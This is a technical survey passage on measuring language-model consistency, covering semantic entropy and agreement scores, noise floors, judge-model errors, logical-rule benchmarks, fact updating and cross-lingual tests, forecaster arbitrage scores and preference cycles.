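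Semantic entropy treats the groups as a probability distribution and measures how spread out it is. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = -0.6\ln 0.6 - 2(0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Raj, Gupta and colleagues use base 2, which gives 1.37 bits for the same answers. Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree, and with five answers it is at most $\ln 5$, or about 1.61 nats. Since that maximum grows with the number of runs, a tester can't fairly compare the entropy of five answers with that of twenty. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this problem, and it is easier to interpret because it estimates the chance that two people who ask the question get the same answer.

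Both semantic scores need some way of deciding what matches. In the 2022 study, Raj and colleagues replaced the test for identical text with a general agreement function $f$:

$$\text{Cons}(Y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} f(y_i,y_j)$$

They tried several functions and compared the scores with the judgements of three volunteers on 903 pairs of answers. The best was entailment, which uses a model to predict whether one answer must be true if the other is. It had a correlation of 0.70 with the human judgements, against 0.52 for a paraphrase detector and 0.32 for a count of shared words. Similarity measures are risky because contradictory answers can be very similar, such as "the seeds are harmless" and "the seeds are harmful".

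A tester should group two answers together only if each entails the other. "He was born in Glasgow" and "he was born in Edinburgh" both entail "he was born in Scotland". If entailment in one direction were enough, "Scotland" would match both cities and could pull two contradictory answers into one group. Requiring both directions keeps all three answers apart, but it counts "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as a disagreement, although they are compatible. The tester has to decide which error matters less for the task.

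#### Scores that need a correct answer

When the items have known answers, a tester can also use accuracy. Sclar and colleagues define a model's spread on a task as its accuracy under the best format minus its accuracy under the worst. Elazar and colleagues use a stricter score that counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right under every wording. A tester can score repeated runs the same way, counting an item only if the model gets it right every time. A model with a 90% chance of getting each item right on each run will get an item right in all of ten runs only 35% of the time, because $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Adding runs can only lower this score or leave it unchanged, so it can only be interpreted alongside the number of runs.

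The scores can rank models in opposite orders. In a hypothetical example, three models answer 100 questions, each in ten formats. There is no sampling noise, and a model that gets a question wrong in several formats gives the same wrong answer each time.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread | Agreeing pairs | Right under all ten formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same 10 questions under every format | 90% throughout | 0 points | 100% | 90% |
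| Fails a different 10 questions under each format | 90% throughout | 0 points | 80% | 0% |
| Fails the same 10 under nine formats, and those plus 40 more under the tenth | 90%, then 50% | 40 points | 92% | 50% |

The second model's spread is zero, although its answer to every question changes with the format. Spread shows whether a benchmark score depends on the format. A person asking one question needs to know the agreement, or the share of items the model always gets right.

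Spread is also sensitive to noise. If ten formats are equivalent but random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between the best and the worst will average about 3.1 points. With 100 formats, it will average about 5. A tester should compare the spread across ten formats with the spread across ten runs of one format.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

Agreement allows an exact comparison between the effect of wording and the noise floor. Suppose that wording 1 produces answers in meaning group $k$ with probability $p_k$, and wording 2 does so with probability $q_k$. The chance that two runs of the same wording agree, averaged over the two wordings, is $W=\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\right)$. The chance that one run of each agree is $A=\sum_k p_k q_k$. The difference is

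$$W-A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$$

The total disagreement across wordings, $1-A$, is the sum of the noise floor, $1-W$, and the part that the change of wording adds, $W-A$. The added part can't be negative, and it is zero only when both wordings produce the same mix of answers.

The tester then rewords the watermelon question and runs it five more times. Three answers now predict a stomach ache, one says a watermelon will grow, and one says the seeds are poisonous. Agreement within this wording is again 3/10. Of the 25 pairs that take one answer from each wording, 4 match, so agreement across wordings is 0.16 and disagreement is 0.84. The noise floor accounts for 0.70 of that disagreement and the rewording adds the other 0.14. Someone who looked only at the disagreement across wordings would have blamed the rewording for all of it. With one question and five runs per wording, these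 estimates are very rough, and $W-A$ can fall below zero by chance. The tester therefore has to average over many questions.

Raj and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023. Answers from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, agreed 82.1% of the time when the question stayed fixed and the temperature varied, but only 53.9% of the time across paraphrases. For Llama 2 13B, the figures were 23.6% and 20.7%, so most of its disagreement occurred even without rewording. The fixed-question figures are only an approximate noise floor, because the temperature changed between runs. Both models are long out of use, but the difference between them shows why a low agreement score across paraphrases is not enough to diagnose sensitivity to wording.

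### Intervals

A test that asks 100 questions in ten wordings each, with five runs per wording, produces 5,000 answers, but the answers to one question are far from independent. If a model scores 70% and the tester treats all 5,000 answers as separate evidence, the standard error is about 0.6 points. If the answers to each question always agreed, the test would have only 100 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 4.6 points. The actual standard error is usually between these two values.

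The tester can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a stability score. For a test with 100 questions, the tester draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and includes every wording and run of each question drawn. The tester then recomputes the score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval. If every question uses the same ten templates, the interval applies only to those templates. To support a claim about templates in general, the tester must resample the templates as well.

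Resampling at the wrong level can change the conclusion. In one experiment, Li and colleagues had a robot policy follow whichever paraphrase it was most confident about at each step. Success rose by 10.0 points compared with using one paraphrase. The 95% interval was 3.2 to 16.8 when they resampled individual attempts, but −1.6 to 22.0 when they resampled the ten tasks those attempts came from. The second interval includes zero, so the gain might have come from a few tasks that happened to suit the method.

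More runs don't reduce every kind of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error* distinguishes the error from items, wordings and repeated runs, which shrinks as more are added, from the error due to choices such as the temperature, the model and the scoring method. Repeating a test a thousand times at one temperature doesn't show how the score would change at another, so the tester should either vary these choices or report how much the score depends on them.

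### ParaRel and the early results

ParaRel contains 328 paraphrases for 38 relations. Elazar and colleagues restricted each model to a list of plausible answers, which made agreement easier. The most consistent model, BERT-large, still gave the same answer to both paraphrases in only 61.1% of pairs. It was right 48.1% of the time under the standard wording, and right under every wording 29.5% of the time. Its answers were more consistent for facts it got right under at least one wording (65.2%) than for facts it never got right (48.1%).

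Some of the disagreement came from the benchmark. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) found facts with two listed answers, such as a games console made by both Sony and Nintendo. Some answer lists contained both "Glasgow" and "Scotland", or both "biology" and "science". Elazar and colleagues' definition treats a city and its country as compatible, but matching the exact text counts them as different. Some patterns also produced awkward English, such as "died at Edinburgh", and every model tested was less consistent on these. After Hagström and colleagues removed the duplicates, LLaMA gave matching answers on 67% of pairs with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and on only 71% with 65 billion.

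Layout mattered at least as much as wording for models of that period. Sclar and colleagues tested 53 tasks with ten random formats each and found a median spread of 7.5 points. For LLaMA-2-13B, one task had a spread of 76 points. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 beat the other by at least 2 points, changing the format reversed the result by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

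### Is the sensitivity an artefact of marking?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of this reported instability came from the way researchers scored the answers. Many earlier tests extracted an answer with a fixed text pattern, so a correct reply in an unexpected form counted as wrong. Others compared the probabilities the model gave to the options instead of having it write an answer, as Sclar and colleagues did for their main results.

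Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and marked the answers with the older methods and with a judge model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when it was marked by probability scoring. When a judge model marked its written answers, its accuracy averaged 90% with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also varied much less between templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

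Marking has to recognise correct answers in different forms, but a judge model isn't the only way to do this. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the conventional marking program checks whether two expressions are algebraically equal, and rankings were as stable with that program as with the judge.

This is good evidence that careless marking produced some of the largest swings in the literature, but weaker evidence that the models' answers are stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and on GPQA Diamond this happened on 48% of questions. These changes largely cancel out in the average, as they do for the second model in the table of imaginary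 models. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as a sign that templates have minimal impact, but it includes questions where a model gave a different wrong answer each time. Some of the 27% may be ordinary noise, since they ran each prompt only once, though their use of greedy decoding should have kept that noise small.

#### Results on newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested six open models, as well as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They asked the models to reply with only the letter of the chosen option, so that no answer would be marked wrong for using a synonym, though a reply that broke the format could still be marked wrong. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy within each group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

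| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and similar damage | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Added information, such as a persona | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

Claude's results fit well with those of Hua and colleagues, because paraphrases made almost no difference to its average score. Damaged text, which Hua and colleagues hadn't tested, did make a difference. GPT-5 lost accuracy on paraphrases as well as damaged text, but it was running with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran each prompt once and took the worst result in each group.

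It is unclear whether reasoning protects a model from damaged text. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude reason before answering, its average loss under three kinds of word damage fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning. In thinking mode, its accuracy fell by 14.7 points under keyboard typos, the largest fall of any leading system in the test. The test used samples of 100, so small differences between systems are unreliable. The losses were greatest on arithmetic word problems, where testers should also check that the typos leave the numbers intact.

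Romanou and colleagues also report that changes of wording account for more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' results, and about half for most open models. They split the variance in correctness into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from the same question being answered correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. Consider two models that each change between right and wrong on 10 questions out of 100, getting each of them right under half the wordings. Wording accounts for 53% of the variance if the first model always gets the other 90 right, and 10% if the second always gets 45 right and 45 wrong. The first model's share is higher only because it makes few other errors, so the share doesn't measure how often answers change. A strong model can have a high share while giving very stable answers, so a tester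 should also report how many questions changed between right and wrong.

### Errors by the judge

A judge model that decides whether answers match makes mistakes, and these matter most when the tested model is stable. Suppose 2% of pairs really disagree, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the pairs that match and 5% of those that disagree. It will mark 6.8% of pairs as disagreeing, and nearly three quarters of those will actually match. A judge that accepts almost any two answers as equivalent causes the opposite problem, making almost every model look stable.

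Judge models are also sensitive to the wording of their own prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on choosing the better of two answers, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was the same under both prompts for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few for a precise rate, and choosing the better of two answers is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution. But the result gives reason to doubt that a judge model is a neutral measuring instrument.

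*JudgeSense* (2026) raises this problem with the work of Hua and colleagues. Using a judge may avoid the exaggerated sensitivity of older marking methods, but the sensitivity that the judge itself adds still has to be measured. Hua and colleagues partly checked this by comparing their judge with human markers, who mostly agreed with it, and by repeating one benchmark with a different judge. The results were very similar for six of the seven models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini did the marking and 2.0 points when Gemini marked its own answers. A tester can find such problems by running the judge twice on a sample of pairs, rewording its instructions, and comparing its decisions with those of people.

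### Agreement by chance

When a question has few possible answers, a model's answers can match by chance. Random answers match half the time on a yes-or-no question and a quarter of the time with four options. A preference for one answer makes chance matches more common. A model that answers yes 90% of the time, whatever the question, will give matching answers in 82% of pairs, because $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$.

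Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

For a model with this preference, an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.17. If the answers were balanced, the same agreement would give 0.70. Kappa is undefined when a model says yes to everything, because observed and expected agreement are both 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The result doesn't show whether the model ignored the questions or whether yes was the right answer to all of them, so the tester needs items with different correct answers.

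### Models that ignore the input

Rewording a question has no effect on a model that ignores it. Such a model is easy to spot when it gives every question the same reply, but harder to spot when it gets good results from another part of the input. The robot study by Li and colleagues includes a good test for this problem.

The experiments used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The robot sees the scene and receives an instruction in words. If rewording the instruction makes no difference, the robot may have understood both versions, or it may have worked out the task from the scene without using the instruction. Earlier researchers left the instruction blank, but a blank instruction is unlike anything in the robot's training, so the robot may default to a familiar behaviour.

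Li and colleagues instead gave the robot the instruction for a different task. The scene, the starting position and the test for success all stayed the same. If the robot still completed the original task, it hadn't needed the instruction. They then calculated

$$\text{language share}=\frac{\text{success with the right instruction}-\text{success with the wrong one}}{\text{success with the right instruction}}$$

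The OpenVLA-OFT policy had a language share of 2% on a group of tasks that involve picking out an object. When the instruction named the wrong object, the policy still fetched the right one 96% of the time, because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. On another group, where the same scene could call for any of ten goals, its language share was 100% and it never succeeded with the wrong instruction.

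This changes the meaning of the stability scores. Rewording caused a clearly measurable drop in OpenVLA-OFT's success only on the second group, where it fell by 10.4 points. The policy looked perfectly stable on the object tasks, but the share of its success that relied on the instruction was only 2% there, so rewording could do little harm. For an older version of the policy, that share was at least 97% everywhere, and paraphrasing lowered success by 15.6 to 38 points. The share is an upper limit on how much a policy needs the instruction, because a fluent wrong instruction can also mislead it.

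The same control works for text. If a model gives an essay the same mark under six filenames, the tester can keep the filename and swap in a much worse essay, which should get a lower mark. Popov's filename test included a similar control, because he could compare the shifts between filenames with the gap between his best and worst documents. For a question about a long report, the tester can keep the report and replace the question with one that has a different answer. If the model still gives its original answer, its agreement across paraphrases of the original question is no evidence that it read any of them.

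## Measuring logical and factual coherence across questions

The answers to different questions can constrain each other. If a model's answer to one question is that a shop opens on Sundays, and its answer to another is that the shop is closed every weekend, a tester can see the contradiction without knowing the shop's hours. To measure such contradictions, the tester writes a logical rule, collects sets of questions that the rule connects, and counts how often the model's answers break it.

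### Four logical rules

The BECEL benchmark (Jang et al., 2022) tests four kinds of logical consistency, as well as agreement across paraphrases. The examples in this table are illustrations, and the rates are the lowest and highest for any of 14 models on any dataset.

| Type | Rule | Example | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negational | Reversing the meaning of a text must change the answer | "A man plays guitar" implies "A man makes music" but not "A man makes no music" | 5.4–90.8% |
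| Symmetric | $f(x,y)=f(y,x)$ | If sentence A means the same as sentence B, then B means the same as A | 3.7–33.3% |
| Transitive | If $X\rightarrow Y$ and $Y\rightarrow Z$, then $X\rightarrow Z$ | If "bank" has the same sense in sentences A and B, and in B and C, it has the same sense in A and C | 2.5–53.1% |
| Additive | If $f(x)=f(y)=c$, then $f(x+y)=c$ | If two film reviews are both positive, the two joined together are positive | 0.0–4.3% |

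Jang and colleagues started from seven existing datasets, covering tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some rules don't apply to some tasks (negating a sentence in a sports story, for example, still leaves a sports story), which left 19 combinations of dataset and rule, seven of them for paraphrases. For each combination, the researchers trained a model on the task and compared its answers on the original items and on altered versions. To reverse a sentence's meaning, they inserted a word such as "not" or replaced an adjective or adverb with its opposite. Three crowd workers then rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only pairs that averaged 2 or less.

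Models were least consistent on negation. In a task that asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, 12 of the 14 models still gave their original answer more than 60% of the time after Jang and colleagues negated one of the sentences. Violation rates were much lower on SNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but they attribute this to a shortcut. About 68% of the SNLI training examples with a negation in the second sentence were labelled "contradiction", so a model could pass by associating "not" with that label.

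Results for the transitive rule also depended on the task. Violation rates were 2.5% to 10.4% on SNLI but 45% to 53% on the word-sense task, about what guessing would produce on a two-way question. SNLI has about 500,000 training examples and the word-sense task about 6,000, so the researchers cut SNLI to 6,000 to see whether size explained the gap. The violation rate of one small model, Electra-base, rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, still far below its 48% on word senses.

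Larger versions of a model were often no more consistent than smaller ones. On one task, the models broke the symmetric rule at rates from 3.7% to 14.5%, while five people who each answered 30 questions broke it 0.7% of the time.

These results are dated, since the models were BERT, GPT-2, T5 and others of that generation. The researchers trained most of them for one task at a time, though T5 learned several tasks together. *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (2023) and *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) later reused BECEL. The 2024 paper reports the share of pairs that keep a rule, while Jang and colleagues report the share that break it, so their figures are not directly comparable.

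### Empty passes and the choice of denominator

A model can satisfy a logical rule even if all its answers are wrong. For example, a model violates the rule "if a golden retriever is a dog, then it is a mammal" only if it labels the premise true and the conclusion false. A model that labels the premise false satisfies the rule however it labels the conclusion.

The violation rate therefore depends on which cases the tester divides by. Suppose two models each face 100 rules of this kind:

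| Model | Premises accepted | Conclusions rejected after accepting the premise | Violations per rule tested | Violations per premise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 90 | 9 | 9% | 10% |
| Poorly informed | 20 | 8 | 8% | 40% |

The poorly informed model looks slightly better if the tester divides the number of broken rules by all 100 rules, but four times worse if the tester divides it by the number of rules the model had a chance to break. The second rate measures coherence better, but the tester should report both, along with the number of premises each model accepted.

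If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a model should keep the label "contradiction" when the tester swaps them. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) reported that BERT was inconsistent about 60% of the time, counting only pairs that BERT had labelled "contradiction" in one order. Jang and colleagues found a rate of only 12.1% for BERT-base on SNLI, but they divided by every pair whose correct label was "contradiction", including pairs where the model never used that label. The two tests also used different sentences, so the denominator may not explain the whole gap.

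For the transitive and additive rules, Jang and colleagues counted only cases where the model had answered both of the original questions correctly. This excludes cases that satisfy the rule only because the model did not accept the premises, but it also makes the score depend partly on accuracy. If a model wrongly accepts two premises and then denies what follows from them, it has contradicted itself, but their score leaves the case out. A test of coherence alone would include every case where the model accepted the premises, whether they were true or false.

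### Results on newer models

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest comparable results, from tests of 12 open base models in the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict the next word of a text but have not been trained as assistants. Comparable figures for today's leading chat models are hard to find.

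A base model's output doesn't directly show whether it accepts a claim, so the researchers inferred this from its next-word predictions. For example, they gave it "A golden retriever is a" and measured the probability of "dog" as the next word. Even a good continuation may have a low probability, because many other words could sensibly follow. The researchers therefore raised each probability by an amount that depends on how widely the model spreads its predictions, and treated the result as the probability that the model treats the word as an acceptable continuation.

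They then calculated the probability that each rule holds, treating the individual predictions as independent. A model passes an item if this probability is higher than a baseline, which is the probability that the rule would hold if every prediction had a probability of one half. For example, the implication "if dog, then mammal" holds in three of the four possible combinations of true and false, so its baseline is 75%. The table gives the percentage of items that each model passed.

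| Rule | Baseline | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 87.5% | 81.0 | 40.4 | 56.4 |
| Implication | 75% | 79.7 | 45.2 | 64.1 |
| A claim and its negation | 50% | 18.5 | 19.2 | 20.9 |
| Two places for one city | 50% | 18.5 | 23.8 | 12.6 |

The larger models mostly did worse than the smaller ones on transitivity and implication. This could be partly because a model can pass by giving the premise a low probability. If a model gives the premise a probability of $p$ and the conclusion a probability of $q$, the implication holds with probability $1-p(1-q)$, and the model passes when $p(1-q)$ is below 0.25. For the premise that a golden retriever is a dog and the conclusion that it is a mammal, a model that gives both a probability of 0.2 passes, because $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. A model that gives the premise 0.9 and the conclusion 0.7 fails, because $0.9\times0.3=0.27$,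 although its answers are more accurate. Comparing the score with chance corrects for rules that are easy to satisfy, but a model can still pass by giving every premise a low probability.

Richardson and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma model rated the conclusion 0.17 more probable than the premise on average, while the 12-billion-parameter version rated it 0.24 less probable. They warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. People write "a golden retriever is a dog" far more often than "a golden retriever is a mammal", and a model that has learned this will give "mammal" a lower probability without treating it as false.

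The same problem affects the results on negation. To pass, a model has to give "dog" a probability above one half after "A golden retriever is a" and below one half after "A golden retriever is not a", or the reverse. It fails if other words get most of the probability in both places. Random probabilities would pass half the time. Scores near 20% show that the two probabilities usually fall on the same side of one half. They don't show that the model, if asked, would say both completed sentences are true.

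### Claims that cannot both be true

Pres and colleagues propose that a model must give contradictory answers to contradictory statements, but this rule would penalise a correct model in their Meiji example. The rule works for a claim and its exact negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It fails for rival claims that are both false, such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in Spain", because a correct model would reject both.

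The rule that works for every contradictory pair is that the model must not answer True to both:

$$R(x_1,x_2)\rightarrow \neg(y_1=\text{True}\wedge y_2=\text{True})$$

When $x_2$ is the exact negation of $x_1$, the tester can also require that the model not answer False to both. If the tester applied this requirement to 100 pairs of rival locations, and both locations were wrong in 60 of the pairs, it would mark a perfect model as inconsistent 60 times. The model could avoid this only by calling a false statement true in each of those pairs.

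Richardson and colleagues also require exactly one of two rival claims to be true, in pairs such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France". This works here because one of the claims is true, but it would be wrong for "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in Spain", since both are false.

The corrected rule is weaker, since it allows three of the four combinations of answers, and a model that answers False to everything always satisfies it. A tester can catch such a model by including exact negations, or groups of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as seven claims that each give a different day of the week for someone's birth. The tester should also count "I don't know" answers separately. Giving that answer to both a claim and its negation isn't a contradiction, so a model could avoid every contradiction by giving it to everything, without its coherence being tested.

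Some pairs of statements contradict each other only given a further fact. "The meeting is in Oslo" and "the meeting is in Sweden" conflict because Oslo is in Norway. A model that accepts both may lack that fact instead of holding incompatible beliefs. The tester should also ask about the linking fact, and report separately the cases where the model knows it.

### Three meanings of "factual consistency"

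Researchers use "factual consistency" for three properties. Novikova and colleagues note that it often means that a summary doesn't contradict its source document. It can also mean agreement with facts about the world. Jang and colleagues combine these two meanings, requiring that output contradict neither common facts nor the given context. Pres and colleagues use the term for agreement among a model's own claims, including after it learns something new.

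A model's output can agree with its source, with the facts, or with the model's other claims, and it can pass one of these tests while failing another. Suppose an article wrongly says that Sydney is Australia's capital. A summary that repeats the error is faithful to the article but factually wrong, while one that silently changes Sydney to Canberra is correct but unfaithful. If the model says elsewhere that Canberra is the capital and that the government sits in the capital, Sydney, it contradicts itself. Only the test for self-contradiction works without a source document or an answer key. One version of it, generator–validator consistency, checks whether a model endorses the answers it has produced.

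#### Whether a learned fact changes other answers

When a model learns a fact, its answers to related questions should change too. Pres and colleagues describe this as updating a picture of the world behind all the model's answers. A developer who corrects a false statement in a model needs to know whether the correction also changes the statements that depend on it.

To measure this, a tester can train a model on a fact it could not have known, such as "Lena Orsk was born in Oslo in 1950", where Lena Orsk is an invented person. The tester then asks four kinds of question:

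- the fact itself, in new words;
- things that follow from it, such as whether she was born in Norway;
- things it rules out, such as whether she was alive in 1940;
- things it doesn't affect, such as where other people were born.

The tester asks all the questions before and after the training. If the model can't repeat the new fact afterwards, its other answers can't be used to judge how learning that fact affects related answers. If it doesn't know that Oslo is in Norway, that gap could explain a wrong answer about the country. The tester uses the questions that the fact shouldn't affect to check whether the model has started to associate everybody with Oslo.

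It also helps to take a copy of the model that wasn't trained on the fact, put the fact in its prompt, and ask it the same questions. If that copy answers well and the trained one doesn't, the model can draw the inference, and the problem is how training stored the fact. Some training methods, such as deductive closure training, aim to teach the model what follows from a new fact as well as the fact itself.

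#### Whether "A is B" gives "B is A"

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named one such failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2024). They found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". For example, a model might learn that Lena Orsk composed a piece called *Winter Glass* and still be unable to say who composed it. A test that asks every question in the same direction as the training text would miss this failure. Pres and colleagues treat reversal as another consistency relation, in which the two inputs express the same fact from opposite ends.

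Some true sentences of the form "A is B" become false when reversed, such as "All golden retrievers are dogs." The test therefore needs a one-to-one relation or a scoring rule that accepts several answers. For example, "Lena's mother is Ingrid" implies that Lena is a child of Ingrid, but a model that names Lena's brother when asked for Ingrid's child would also be correct.

Stating the fact in the prompt is again a useful control. If the model can name the composer when the prompt contains "Lena Orsk composed *Winter Glass*", it can reverse the relation, and its failure without that sentence is a failure to retrieve the fact from the title. The tester can also compare the probabilities of the right name and other names after training, which would detect partial learning too weak to change the model's answer.

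#### Whether facts survive a change of language

A model should normally give the same answer to a factual question in every language it supports. As with rewording, accuracy scores only set limits on how often the answers disagree. If a model gets 90% of single-answer questions right in English and 70% right in Welsh, its answers in the two languages disagree on between 20% and 40% of the questions.

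For this reason, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) compared how a model ranks possible answers in different languages, separately from whether it gets them right. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) tests whether a model's answers change between languages, and has the model translate the questions itself. Because the model wrote the translation, a different answer to it is harder to excuse. However, the model may have translated the question badly and then answered the bad translation correctly. A bilingual reader can identify these cases by checking the translations of the questions that got different answers.

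According to Novikova and colleagues, several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models gave different facts in different languages. One, by Qi and colleagues, links this problem to how learned facts spread between languages. When researchers edited a new fact into a model, the change was less likely to appear in languages less similar to English. These results predate current models, but the test is easy to repeat by training a model on a fact in one language and asking about it in another.

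Some answers should change with the language of the question. Someone who asks in French which number to call for an ambulance is probably in a different country from someone who asks in Japanese, so the tester should name the country in the question. The tester should also treat "Munich" and "München" as the same answer.

### Forecasts and sure bets

A tester can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other before the outcomes are known. Suppose a model assigns a party a 0.70 probability of winning an election and, in another conversation, a 0.45 probability of not winning. The two should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.15. If the model traded at these prices, a bettor could sell it one ticket that pays 1 if the party wins and another that pays 1 if it doesn't. The bettor would collect 1.15 and pay out 1 whatever happened, gaining 0.15.

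Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score for ten different rules. Their bettor trades with an automated market that changes its prices as people bet, so the profit is smaller than 0.15. The bettor moves the two prices to a consistent pair, $p$ and $1-p$, chosen to give the same profit whether the party wins or loses. If the model's forecasts are $a$ for the event and $b$ for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

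$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

For forecasts of 0.70 and 0.45, the bettor moves the prices to about 0.63 and 0.37, and $V$ is about 0.024. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when $V$ is at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6.

This score penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum that is 0.10 away from 1, as do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, but the first pair has a $V$ of about 0.057, more than five times that of the second. This seems sensible because probabilities of 1% and 11% imply very different bets. Using profit for every rule also puts the ten scores in the same unit, so the tester can add them up.

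#### How far the scores track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, most of them on 5,000 groups of related questions. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and concerned events after the models' training data ended whose outcomes were already known. The researchers could therefore compare consistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), where a lower score is better.

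The table shows the correlation between the average violation and the Brier score for some of the rules. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. $F(P)$ is the forecast for event $P$, and $F(Q\mid P)$ is the forecast for $Q$ if $P$ happens.

| Rule | Condition | Does answering 50% to everything pass? | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
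| Negation | $F(P)+F(\neg P)=1$ | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | $F(P)=F(Q)$ if $P$ and $Q$ mean the same | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | $F(P)\le F(Q)$ if $P$ implies $Q$ | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)=F(P\wedge Q)$ | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule was by far the best guide in this table, and the negation rule gave the wrong sign on news questions. One likely reason is that a forecaster can pass the simpler rules without knowing anything about the questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes negation and paraphrase. By their formulas, this forecaster passes seven of the ten rules but fails the conditional rule, because $0.5\times0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5.

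These correlations are promising, but they come from a small set of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The combined profit score correlated only slightly more strongly. An alternative score, which measures how many standard deviations a set of forecasts lies from a consistent one, reached 0.85 on market questions and 0.66 on news questions.

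Making a forecaster more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer several related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to the consistent values a bettor would choose. This reduced violations of the rules they adjusted for, but didn't reliably help with other rules or improve the Brier score. So a consistency score may help compare ordinary forecasters, but it is less informative about a forecaster adjusted to do well on it.

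Violations were common even in o1-mini, one of the strongest reasoning models of the time. On market questions, its answers broke the negation rule in 58% of cases and the paraphrase rule in 56%. Some of these violations may be noise, and repeating the identical questions would show how many. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which testers can use on current models without waiting for the outcomes.

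### Preferences that go in circles

Preferences are even harder to check against an answer key, because people can reasonably disagree about which of two summaries is better. But a model that prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A can't rank the three. The classic argument against such preferences is that someone who held them would pay a little each time to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with the original item and less money.

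Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured how often a model's preferences form a cycle. Their program draws a random set of $K$ items, has the model compare them in pairs, and checks for a cycle. The transitivity score is the share of sets without one. They also measured whether the model chose the same winner after they swapped the order of the two items, and whether it reversed its choice when they asked the opposite question, such as which summary was worse.

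The transitivity score depends heavily on $K$, the number of items in the set. Five items form ten pairs, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sets of choices, of which only $5!=120$ give a ranking. A model choosing at random would score about 12% on sets of five, but 75% on sets of three. (Liu and colleagues give the number of possible combinations as $2^K$, but it is $2^{K(K-1)/2}$.) A tester can compare transitivity scores only if the sets have the same $K$.

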